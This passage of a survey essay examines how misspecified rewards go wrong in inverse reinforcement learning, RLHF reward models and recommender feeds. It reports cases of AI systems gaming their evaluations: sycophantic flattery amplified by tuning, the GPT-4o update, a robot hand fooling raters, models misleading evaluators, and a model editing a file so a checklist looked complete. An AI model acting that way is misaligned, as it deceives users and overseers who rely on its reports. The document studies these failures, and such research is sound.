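In one of their examples, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines which end of the range they prefer. Suppose the observer sees the person choose 0.9 and infers that θ is close to 1. But perhaps people with θ below 0.001 are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a number within a tiny interval around 0.9. If the interval is narrow enough, this quirk hardly affects their overall behaviour, yet it makes a θ below 0.001 by far the best explanation of the choice.

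Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to occur exactly where the observer happened to look. They then prove a more hopeful result under a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that an action which becomes less attractive as a reward parameter rises can't become more attractive again as it rises further. For example, raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. Under this condition,

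average of ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

where θ* and θ̂ are the true and inferred reward parameters, D is the KL divergence averaged over the situations the person visits, and c is larger the more strongly the condition holds. Since the left side is a square, D has to fall to a quarter of its size to halve the bound on the typical distance.

If the person's only bias is a wrong discount factor or a false belief about the dynamics, D is at most proportional to the size of that bias. This bound can be very loose. With two actions, rewards of up to 1 point, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the bound is 3.6, whereas D is only 0.7 when a person always takes the same action and the model gives each action a probability of 50%.

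The experiments were more encouraging than these constants suggest. On three small grids, simulated people could stop at a nearby square worth 1 point or head for a more valuable goal past pools of lava. The learner had to infer the goal's value. Moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time, but some people underestimated this risk and others were short-sighted. In both cases, the error in the inferred value grew at most in proportion to D. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad, with simulated players who misjudged their engines or had not finished learning.

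Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a network to imitate them. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed they were near-optimal misjudged where they were trying to land. As the researchers gradually replaced this assumption with the imitation of the real players, the inferred landing place became steadily more accurate. This is good evidence that, with real human biases, small errors in the model of the player can lead to only small errors in the inferred reward. But the learner had to infer only one number, and each change to its model brought it closer to a copy of the players' actual behaviour. Researchers who revise a psychological theory can't be sure that their changes make it more accurate.

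### What each standard model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which errors are completely harmless. They assume unlimited data and count a learned reward as good enough if it has the same best policies as the true one or, by a stricter standard, if it ranks all policies the same way. They prove a general rule for any model that meets the chosen standard when it is correct. The model tolerates a person's real behaviour exactly when that person acts as the model would predict for some equally good reward. Applied to the three standard models, the rule gives these results:

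| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies correct | Errors that leave the whole ranking correct |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Noisily optimal | Any, if people take every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness only |

The noisily optimal model is the most robust to errors about how people decide. Suppose someone picks the worse of two roads on 10% of mornings, however much is at stake. This violates the model, in which mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. With β = 1, the learner infers that the better road is worth log 9 ≈ 2.2 points more, whether the true difference is 1 point or 1,000. It still recommends the better road, but its inferred reward can't be used to decide whether a small gain at one junction is worth a large loss at another.

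A wrong β is harmless in the table because it only rescales the reward. If the learner assumes a β twice as large as the true one, it infers reward gaps half as large, and the ranking of policies stays the same. This doesn't contradict the results of Ghosal and colleagues, because their learners had five pieces of feedback instead of unlimited data, and a few mistakes in that feedback could easily distort the reward they inferred.

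None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. Skalse and Abate found the discount factor result surprising, because researchers often choose that factor somewhat arbitrarily. In 2023 they presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would still give a nearly correct ranking. But their 2024 paper showed that no matter how close the assumed discount factor is to the real one, the STARC distance isn't guaranteed to be below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means exact opposites.

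Potential shaping explains why. The commuter from the earlier example can drive between her home, a bakery and her office. A learner that assumes γ = 0.9 can add the shaping term 0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward without making the fit any worse. If her real γ is 0.89, the part 0.89Φ(s′) − Φ(s) cancels out as she drives around, but an extra 0.01Φ(s′) remains. With a potential of 10,000 at the bakery and zero elsewhere, every arrival at the bakery earns a spurious 100 points. A machine that planned with this reward and her real γ would drive back and forth between her home and the bakery forever. A smaller error in γ can have the same effect if the potential is larger.

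A wrong model of the dynamics causes similar errors. If the learner's model gives Ann and Ben's gamble even odds when the true odds are 51 to 49, the gamble's value under a reward that fits their choices perfectly can be wrong by any amount, just as it can after the odds change.

Skalse and Abate also prove that, for the noisily optimal and maximum causal entropy models, tiny changes in the observed behaviour can turn the inferred reward into almost its opposite. A commuter with β = 1 who prefers the river road to the bridge by 0.01 points takes it on 50.25% of mornings. If she prefers the bridge by the same amount, she takes the river road on 49.75%. An error of half a percentage point can thus reverse the inferred preference. Under STARC, which ignores the size of a reward, this is a complete reversal, even though the two routes differ by only a hundredth of a point. The result is more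 worrying if the learner has overestimated β, because someone who chooses almost at random may care a great deal and simply choose badly.

Hong and colleagues bound the harm from a wrong discount factor, while Skalse and Abate show that even a tiny error can cause severe harm. The two results are compatible because they differ in which rewards the learner may consider. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward fits the data best, which rules out a huge potential at the bakery. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption usually fails in practice. They also criticise measuring error by the squared distance between reward parameters, since two rewards can be close by that measure and still rank policies in opposite orders.

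However, Skalse and Abate's examples depend on rewards that few people would consider plausible. They acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of the worst cases, provided the true reward is still allowed. A designer who knows the form of the reward and only has to infer a few numbers has good reason to hope that small errors about human decision-making will cause only small errors in the inferred reward. There is much less reason to hope for this when the reward is a neural network that can assign almost any score to any situation.

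### Rating a situation by what it leads to

Even a slight bias toward clips that end in a promising situation can severely distort the inferred reward. People tend to show this bias when they compare short clips of behaviour, but the standard formula assumes that they count only the rewards within each clip. A learner that uses this formula therefore treats a situation's prospects as a reward.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* illustrates the danger with an example that has three states: a start worth 0 points, a halfway point worth −1, and a goal worth M. The machine usually waits at the start, because each step gives it only a small chance of moving to the halfway point. From there it can continue to the goal, after which it returns to the start. If M is 20 and the chance of leaving the start is 1%, a machine that always heads for the goal earns 19 points in about 102 steps, or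 about 0.19 per step.

Suppose people like to see the machine getting close, so the learned reward gives the halfway point 1 point instead of −1. Staying there earns 1 learned point per step, while continuing to the goal earns only about 0.21. The machine therefore stays forever and loses a point of true reward on every step, which is the worst possible result. Potential shaping also rewards progress towards a goal, but it rewards only arriving at a state, so it doesn't encourage the machine to stay halfway.

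The paper proves that the standard method can learn the total future reward expected from a situation instead of the reward of the situation itself. If people compare single steps and judge them partly by where they lead, then with enough data the learned reward equals this expected total, apart from a constant. Longer clips produce a mixture of the two.

The paper includes no new experiment but finds the same pattern in Ibarz and colleagues' work on Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The learned reward had risen as the agent climbed, which fits the theory. How often this happens outside games is unknown.

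People sometimes rate an action by its advantage, meaning how it compares with the best action available. Mistaking these ratings for rewards would do less harm. The paper cites a result by Knox and colleagues that a learner that makes this mistake still finds the best policy. The best action always scores zero and every other action scores less, so the learner can't accumulate points by staying halfway. But Knox and colleagues also found that agents did badly when the learned ratings were only approximately right.

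### Knowing the bias and learning it

Hong and colleagues cite a finding by Chan, Critch and Dragan that a learner can sometimes infer the reward better from an irrational person than from an optimal one, if it knows how the person is irrational. Chan and colleagues simulated irrational people by altering the calculation a rational agent uses to value its options, for instance by making it short-sighted.

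Alice's case shows how this is possible. If she were rational and wrote the paper on day 1, we would learn only that R is more than 1, because working has a reward of −1. Suppose instead we know that she discounts anything d days away by a factor of 1/(1 + d). She works on the last day only if −1 + R/2 is above zero, so R must be more than 2. She puts the work off on day 8 only if working tomorrow seems better, so R must be less than 3. If she does both, R is between 2 and 3.

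The difficulty is finding out which bias a person has. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations on several similar tasks and, according to Hong and colleagues, concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would suggest.

### Repairs for particular kinds of mistake

Work from 2026 concentrates on narrower kinds of mistake. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study people who are still learning, such as someone who tries several genres of film before discovering that they like thrillers. If the person's choices gradually become noisily optimal with a known β, the learner can simply count them:

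estimated lead of a over b = (1/β) × log(times a was chosen / times b was chosen)

Suppose the commuter chooses between the two roads at random for 100 mornings while she gets to know them, and then chooses based on a true lead of 5 points with β = 0.2. The estimated lead is about 4.5 points after another 1,000 mornings and about 4.9 after another 10,000. Because she stops choosing at random, her early mistakes affect the estimate less as more mornings are added.

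Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error shrinks towards zero in this way, although the guarantee is weak if the person hardly ever chooses some options. They didn't test the method on real people. The method also depends on the person eventually learning the truth, so it wouldn't help with a commuter who keeps believing the bridge takes 28 minutes.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, deal with inattention. Someone who shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee may concentrate on keeping it upright and forget to keep it away from a laptop. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own level of attention:

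P(path) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ fᵢ(path))

Here fᵢ is the total of feature i along the path, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects the demonstrations. If the cup passes the laptop at widely varying distances, the person may not care about the laptop (θᵢ is near zero) or may not have paid attention to it (βᵢ is near zero).

In one approach, a language model first removes features that are probably irrelevant to the task. The robot then looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, using simulations to judge how much variation is normal. It names the feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations that take that feature into account. To infer the reward, it uses the new demonstrations for that feature and the original ones for the others.

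In simulations with ten initial demonstrations and up to five more, this generally worked better than asking about features at random. Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a real robot arm. They measured how much the new demonstrations changed the quality of the robot's choice of movements, on a scale where 1 is the full range from worst to best. When the robot named the neglected feature, the score rose by an average of 0.021. It fell by 0.018 when the robot asked for more demonstrations without explanation, and by 0.016 when the robot first showed what it had learned.

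The effect is small, and part of the difference may come from the analysis. When the robot had given an explanation, the learner relied on the new demonstrations for the neglected feature and on the original ones for the rest, because the robot had directed people's attention to that feature. In the other two conditions, the learner treated all the demonstrations alike, so the scores combine the effects of the explanation and the weighting.

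New demonstrations of a neglected feature can be hard to give, so *Asking Smarter Questions* uses comparisons instead. The robot keeps what it has learned about well-demonstrated features, discards its conclusions about neglected ones and assumes that irrelevant ones don't matter. It then picks the most informative comparisons. In simulation, this beat the standard method by an average of 13.0% after five questions. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in a task where a robot carried a kitchen utensil near a person and a stove.

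In a study with 12 people, discarding the doubtful conclusions and naming the neglected feature each improved the inferred reward, and doing both worked better than either alone. Naming the feature also made the questions easier to answer. But it becomes a problem if the robot does it for too long, because people who attend only to the distance from the laptop reveal nothing about how they would trade it off against keeping the cup upright. In some simulations, the results got worse after the first few questions. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others.

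In both studies with people, the researchers told the robot which feature had received too little attention. The studies therefore show that asking about the right feature helps, but they don't test whether the robot can identify that feature with real people. Variation between demonstrations is also an unreliable sign of inattention. A commuter who has never heard of the bridge never pays a toll, so her trips don't vary in tolls. The robot would probably infer that she is careful to avoid tolls, and it would not ask about them.

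## Reward models for language models and how hard they are optimised

Developers of chatbots use people's judgements of answers to train a reward model, a neural network that scores answers to prompts. They then adjust a language model until its answers score highly. This process, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can be very effective. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites a 2022 result in which human raters preferred a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to one with 175 billion without comparable training. But reward models contain errors, and the harm these do depends on how hard developers optimise for the reward model's scores.

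### From comparisons to a tuned model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Developers train a language model on examples of good answers. The result is the reference model.
2. The reference model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people mark the one they prefer.
3. Developers train a reward model, often a copy of the reference model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. They adjust it until the standard formula for noisy comparisons makes people's choices as probable as possible.
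4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to maximise its average score minus β times its drift from the reference model.

Drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answer probabilities of the original and tuned language models, so it is zero before tuning. The penalty keeps the language model near the kinds of answer that the reward model scores accurately. Here β sets how heavily drift is penalised, not how reliably a person chooses. A higher β means weaker optimisation.

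The best possible outcome of step 4 has an exact formula:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The tuned model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x is the reference model's probability times exp(score/β), divided by Z(x), which again makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. A noisily optimal person follows the same rule, but starts from even odds instead of the reference model's probabilities. Real training only approximates this result.

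Rafailov and colleagues' method, direct preference optimisation, inverts the formula. It uses the change in two answers' relative probability after tuning to calculate the difference in score that would have caused that change. They can therefore fit the language model directly to people's comparisons, without training a separate reward model. A reward is still implicit in the tuned model's probabilities.

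### Errors that change nothing

Suppose a reward model scores every answer to a certain medical question 5 points too low. The error multiplies both the exponential for each answer and Z by exp(−5/β), so it cancels and the tuned model gives exactly the same answers. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this holds for any constant added to the scores of all answers to a prompt, and that comparisons can't reveal the constant because people compare answers to the same prompt. The data leave only this constant undetermined, and it doesn't affect tuning, so the reward passes the test that Skalse and colleagues proposed. The reward would fail that test if a developer used it to compare average scores across prompts and find the questions that the language model answers worst.

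Best-of-n sampling tolerates even more mismatch between the learned reward and true preferences. It leaves the language model unchanged, draws n answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the result depends only on how the reward model ranks the answers. Scores of 1 and 2 lead to the same choice as scores of 1 and 100, whereas a model tuned on these scores would respond very differently to the two gaps.

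### A small error under growing pressure

Imagine that someone asks a chatbot for an opinion on a weak business plan. An honest answer is truly worth 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, but the reward model scores them 1.0 and 1.1. The reference model gives each answer half the time. After tuning, the odds of flattery are exp(0.1/β) to 1:

| Tuning | Probability of flattery | Average score | Average true worth |
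|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.050 | 0.900 |
| β = 1 | 0.52 | 1.052 | 0.895 |
| β = 0.05 | 0.88 | 1.088 | 0.824 |
| β = 0.01 | nearly 1 | 1.100 | 0.800 |

The reward model's error is the same in every row, but it hardly affects the answers at β = 1 and determines almost all of them at β = 0.01. Best-of-n sampling selects a flattering answer whenever at least one of the n answers is flattering, so the probability of flattery is 0.75 with two samples, 0.94 with four and over 0.999 with ten. These probabilities would be the same if the reward model overrated flattery by far less, provided flattering answers still scored highest.

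In this example tuning only does harm, because the reward model ranks the two answers wrongly and there is nothing else to improve. If we add a useless answer that is worth 0 and scores 0, and the reference model gives all three answers equally often, the average true worth starts at 0.60. It rises to about 0.87 at β = 0.25, because the useless answer has almost disappeared, and then falls to 0.80 as the flattering answer replaces the honest one. The average score rises throughout. Researchers call the fall in true worth overoptimisation.

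### How overoptimisation looks in practice

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern in language models. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the large one, then optimised a language model against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

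If d is the square root of the drift, two simple formulas fitted the large model's score:

best-of-n: gain = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b log d)

In the best-of-n formula, a measures how fast optimisation helps at first, and b measures how fast errors offset that gain. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it later predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher peaks and less overoptimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. Two language models of different sizes peaked at almost the same distance.

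Later work has found the same curve in many settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train no separate reward model, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes. The pattern can also appear when only the prompt changes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a case in which a model's score for matching the desired explanations rose from 23% to 80% after the prompt was altered. The model had picked up the right vocabulary but identified defects no more precisely.

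In a severe case from *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model lost 43 percentage points of accuracy during training. Of 320 test questions, it got 141 wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and only 4 right that it had previously answered incorrectly. Its answers grew by an average of 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon.

### When more optimisation makes answers worse

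Optimising an imperfect reward model doesn't have to reduce true quality. Gao and colleagues consider a score that is the true quality plus independent noise, both following a bell curve. True quality then rises with the score, though only half as much if quality and noise vary equally. Because true quality did fall in their experiments, they attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, a reward model may favour ever longer answers, just as the reward for speed favoured a car that kept accelerating.

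Gui and colleagues prove that the outcome of best-of-n sampling depends on how common large errors are in the reward model's scores. If the errors follow a bell curve, more samples always help. If large errors are somewhat more common, quality levels off below the best possible. If very large errors are common enough, the top-scoring answer is eventually the one whose score is most overestimated, and quality falls back to that of a random answer. Quality can end up even lower if the scores are noisiest for bad answers, because the highest scores then go mostly to bad answers that the reward model has greatly overrated.

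They then examined 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 answers per prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations, the answers scoring in the top eighth were worse than average, and all six involved writing code. Choosing one reward model's highest-scoring answer out of 32, instead of a random one, lowered the share of correct programs by 17 percentage points. These results suggest that severe overoptimisation is uncommon with this modest amount of optimisation. They can't show what would happen with thousands of samples, because a defect in the top 0.1% of scores hardly affects a choice among 32.

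A developer also needs to know how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a rule for M comparisons and a drift limit K:

largest possible gain ≈ constant × √min(log M, K)

The drift limit K restricts how selective a language model can be, because it keeps the model close to the reference model. The number of comparisons M also matters, because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and if quality follows a bell curve, the best of these improves only very slowly as M grows. If K is well below log M, the developer wastes information, and if it is well above, the extra drift mostly exploits errors in the reward model. K should therefore rise with the logarithm of M, so ten times as many comparisons justify raising it by only about 2.3 units.

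Aouad and colleagues tested the rule by having a 70-billion-parameter reward model label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). With noiseless labels, √log M explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the best achievable gain, while a straight line in M explained less than 60%. Returns to data clearly diminish. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. The exact formula is less certain because log M fit almost as well for the smallest reward model. The labels came from a model rather than from people, as in the work of Gao and colleagues.

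### Whether an accurate reward model produces a good language model

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs of responses it ranks the way people do. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that accuracy alone can't predict how quickly a language model trained with it will improve.

Reinforcement learning makes higher-scoring answers more likely, so it needs noticeable differences in score between the answers that the language model tends to give. A reward model can rank all of these answers correctly and still score them almost identically. Razin and colleagues measure the differences by the variance of the scores. They show that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to one over the cube root of this variance. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten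 times longer.

They tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. A high-quality reward model again stood in for the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of comparisons and made a sixth by squeezing the true scores together without changing their order. All six used the same overall scale. The table shows how well various properties predicted the rise in true reward after one pass through the training prompts, where 1 is a perfect correlation:

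| Property of the reward model | Correlation with the rise in true reward |
|---|---|
| Variance of its scores | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the language model's own answers | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on answers from a standard dataset | −0.51 |
| Variance and accuracy combined | 0.94 |

The negative numbers come from only six reward models, one of which was perfectly accurate but designed to work poorly for training, so they don't show that accuracy is harmful. The result for variance and accuracy combined is more informative, because it suggests that a reward model needs both. In a related experiment with public reward models, the one with the greatest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise as much.

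For the first couple of passes, training on some learned rewards raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed. A developer who plans only light tuning may therefore do better with a less accurate reward model, but accuracy matters more as tuning increases. The best choice also depended on the language model, so no leaderboard can identify the best reward model for everyone.

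Best-of-n sampling avoids the problem of slow learning, and Razin and colleagues note that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. For imperfect reward models, Gui and colleagues found that accuracy was about as good as their own measure, which uses only the top scores, at predicting where limiting n would help.

But a reward model that is accurate on average can still make a disastrous error. Suppose the chatbot's reference model gives one further answer to the question about the business plan once in a thousand times. The answer's true value is 0, but the reward model scores it 1.5. About one in 500 random pairs of answers includes it, so it barely affects measured accuracy. After tuning, the chatbot gives this answer 0.2% of the time with β = 1 and 84% of the time with β = 0.05. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*,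 treats tuning as the same kind of exponential reweighting and proves that it can amplify a mismatch between the learned reward and true quality.

### What raters approve of and what they value

In all these experiments, the labels are correct by definition. Gao and colleagues point out that real labels can also differ from what people want, and that their experiments don't capture this. Collecting more comparisons would not remove this difference, or other biases that raters share.

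The best-studied case is sycophancy, in which a language model agrees with the user's view even if it is false. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues found this behaviour in several commercial assistants and traced part of it to human judgements. In existing comparison data, people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) reports that this was still true after Sharma and colleagues controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

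Shapira and colleagues work out when tuning makes sycophancy worse. For a given prompt, tuning increases agreement with the user's mistake exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher over answers that agree with the mistake than over answers that correct it.

Whether tuning raises or lowers agreement can therefore depend on how strongly the model is tuned. Suppose the reference model corrects the user half the time, always in the same words, and otherwise picks one of ten agreeing answers at random. Raters prefer each of nine agreeing answers to the correction 60% of the time. The tenth is dangerous, and they prefer it to the correction only 1% of the time. A reward model that fits these rates scores the nine about 0.4 points above the correction and the tenth 4.6 points below it. The average agreeing answer then scores slightly less than the correction, so very weak tuning slightly reduces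 agreement. At β = 0.2, however, agreement rises from 50% to 87%, because the tuned model has dropped the dangerous answer and favours the other nine.

Shapira and colleagues tested how common such rewards are by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. They generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Best-of-n sampling then made agreement more common on those prompts as n grew, and less common on the rest. Stronger optimisation therefore helped on most prompts, because the reward models favoured the truth there, but an average over all prompts could hide the ones where it increased agreement with the mistake.

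### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to the GPT-4o model in its chatbot ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

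The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. This is OpenAI's own early assessment, not a controlled experiment, so it can't show how much the ratings contributed.

The tests before the release had the same gap as the reward, because none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and later called this the wrong decision. A thumbs-up is much stronger evidence that someone liked an answer than that the answer was good for them, particularly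 if they had asked for personal advice whose consequences would appear only later.

Thumbs-up ratings may be especially prone to this problem because the person who rates the answer also wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such raters produce more sycophantic rewards than independent raters do, since a user who holds a mistaken belief will tend to favour answers that agree with it. They didn't test this. If they are right, developers could reduce the problem by having other people compare the answers.

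### Raters who misunderstand what they see

Raters can also want the right thing and misjudge whether they are getting it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recalls an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching on video sometimes rewarded the hand when it was merely between the ball and the camera, because they thought it had grasped the ball. The paper also cites experiments by Wen and colleagues in which language models misled people who had too little time or expertise to check answers to questions and programming tasks. These people thought the models had performed better than they had. Training that rewards whatever convinces raters can make wrong answers more convincing without making them right.

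Lang and Forré propose interpreting feedback according to what the raters believe happened. They assume that people value behaviour as a weighted sum of features, and that a rater's score applies the same weights to the features the rater thinks are present. Suppose the raters care about whether the hand is close to the ball and whether it has grasped it. They give 10 points to a clip in which the hand only hovers in front of the ball, because they mistake this for a grasp. A learner that ignores the mistake would assign 10 points to hovering, whereas one that accounts for it would infer only that closeness and grasping are worth 10 points together.

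A second clip can settle how the points divide between closeness and grasping. If the camera shows the gap between hand and ball, and the raters give 2 points, closeness must be worth 2 and grasping 8. The learner can then assign 2 points to hovering and 10 to a real grasp, even though the raters never saw a real grasp. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears whenever the raters' beliefs vary enough across the clips to cover every combination of features that can occur.

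The weakness of this approach is that someone has to know what the raters believe. If the raters had noticed the gap in the first clip and given 10 points for good positioning, the learner would wrongly attribute those points to grasping instead of closeness. Lang and Forré show that a more flexible model can replace an exact account of the raters' beliefs if it can represent the true one and the data still determine the answer. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI systems but haven't tried it.

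### Limiting drift

The simplest response to all these errors is to optimise less. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, penalising drift had the same effect as stopping early. At any given drift, the true score was the same with or without the penalty, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Limiting optimisation can therefore stop a language model near its highest true score without raising that score.

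New comparisons can raise the peak, because people then judge the answers the language model has learned to give. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds b × d × log k to the final gain. Going from one round to two would add as much as going from two to four, so each further round adds less. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also reports diminishing returns from retraining.

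A developer who has some answers known to be right or wrong can use them to choose a maximum n for each task. Gui and colleagues chose the maximum using half of their data and tested it on the other half. In the six combinations with bad top scores, it raised the share of correct answers by about 9 percentage points compared with always taking the best of 32.

Limiting optimisation does less to prevent sycophancy, because the reward model scores flattery above honesty from the start. In the business plan example, even the weak tuning at β = 1 makes flattery slightly more common. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief, and they derive the smallest penalty that stops tuning from increasing such answers. If the user believes the weak plan is strong, this penalty is 0.1, which makes the two scores equal. The chatbot would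 then still flatter half the time. Reproducing the true difference in worth would require a penalty of 0.3, but finding that number requires knowing what the answers are really worth. The penalty also depends on software that recognises agreement, and strong optimisation could exploit that software's errors too.

### Checkable rewards and written principles

For some tasks, developers can replace human approval with an automatic check. Software can test whether a program works or verify a formal proof. Shapira and colleagues argue that if a reward based on such a check favours agreement over truth, the check was badly specified, whereas a reward model with the same bias may be reproducing its raters' preferences faithfully. Checks look especially promising for code, because Gui and colleagues found reward models with bad top scores only on code.

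However, a check covers only what it measures. Lang and Forré describe an experiment by Denison and colleagues in which a language model edited a file so that a checklist looked complete to a simulated evaluator. No test can verify that an opinion on a business plan will benefit the person who asked for it.

Written principles apply more widely. Developers write down what a good answer should do, and people or AI models judge answers against it. Shapira and colleagues see their findings as support for this approach, because explicit rules need not reflect raters' preference for agreement. But the rules have to affect both training and testing. OpenAI's Model Spec, which publicly describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

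Language models can also overoptimise written rubrics. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained language models on rubric scores and evaluated them on a separate benchmark. In the medical experiment, the benchmark score peaked at 31% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the rubric score kept rising to 72%. In the science experiment, the benchmark score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

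After the rollback, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release if testers raise serious concerns about a model's behaviour, even if users' ratings are good. The testers' concerns can therefore block a release independently of the reward, which is useful as long as they can recognise the problem.

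## Recommendation systems that infer wants from clicks

A recommendation system chooses which posts, videos or products to show someone, usually by predicting what they will click on, watch or buy. Billions of people use social media feeds that work this way, and researchers can ask them whether they wanted what they saw. Recommendation is therefore a good test of whether a score that predicts behaviour also captures what people value. Both revealed preferences (the wants researchers infer from people's actions) and stated preferences (the wants people report) can differ from what people value.

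### From predicted clicks to a ranking

In 2023, Twitter (now X) published the formula that ranks its feed. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, no major social media platform had done this before. For each post, the system predicts the probability that the user will take various actions, and computes

score = sum over actions of (weight × predicted probability)

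Posts with higher scores appear higher in the feed. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, by New York University's CSMaP research centre, reports the weights that the data scientist Jeff Allen found in the published files. A like counted half as much as a retweet, a reply as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answered as much as 75 retweets.

Suppose a recommendation system gives a like 0.5 points, a retweet 1 point and a reply 27 points. If a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo, a 1% chance of retweeting it and a 0.5% chance of replying, the photo scores 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.135 = 0.195. An insulting political post might have a 2% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a retweet and a 3% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.83. The political post ranks higher, although the user is five times as likely to like the photo.

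This can happen even if every prediction is correct. If a user replies to insults and regrets it, a system that predicts the replies perfectly will still keep showing insults. As Christiano argued, a complete record of what people do doesn't show which actions are mistakes. The predictions also don't show what a reply is worth to the user, so the company has to decide that when it sets the weights. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a general fault of algorithms meant to identify preferences by predicting clicks.

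In January 2026, X released code for a new version of its recommendation system, in which a neural network based on the language model Grok replaced many hand-made rules, according to PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets*. This may improve the predictions, but the score is still a weighted sum of them. The system also predicts whether the user will block, mute or report an author, and gives these actions negative weights, according to PPC Land's *X’s algorithm source code drops*. The negative weights should help with posts that people openly reject, but not with posts that they reply to and later wish they had ignored.

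### An impulsive self and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a feed to a bowl of crisps at a party. A guest empties the bowl without thinking, and a kind host refills it, although the guest was hoping someone would take it away. To show that a platform can make the same mistake without being greedy, the paper assumes one that aims only to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay.

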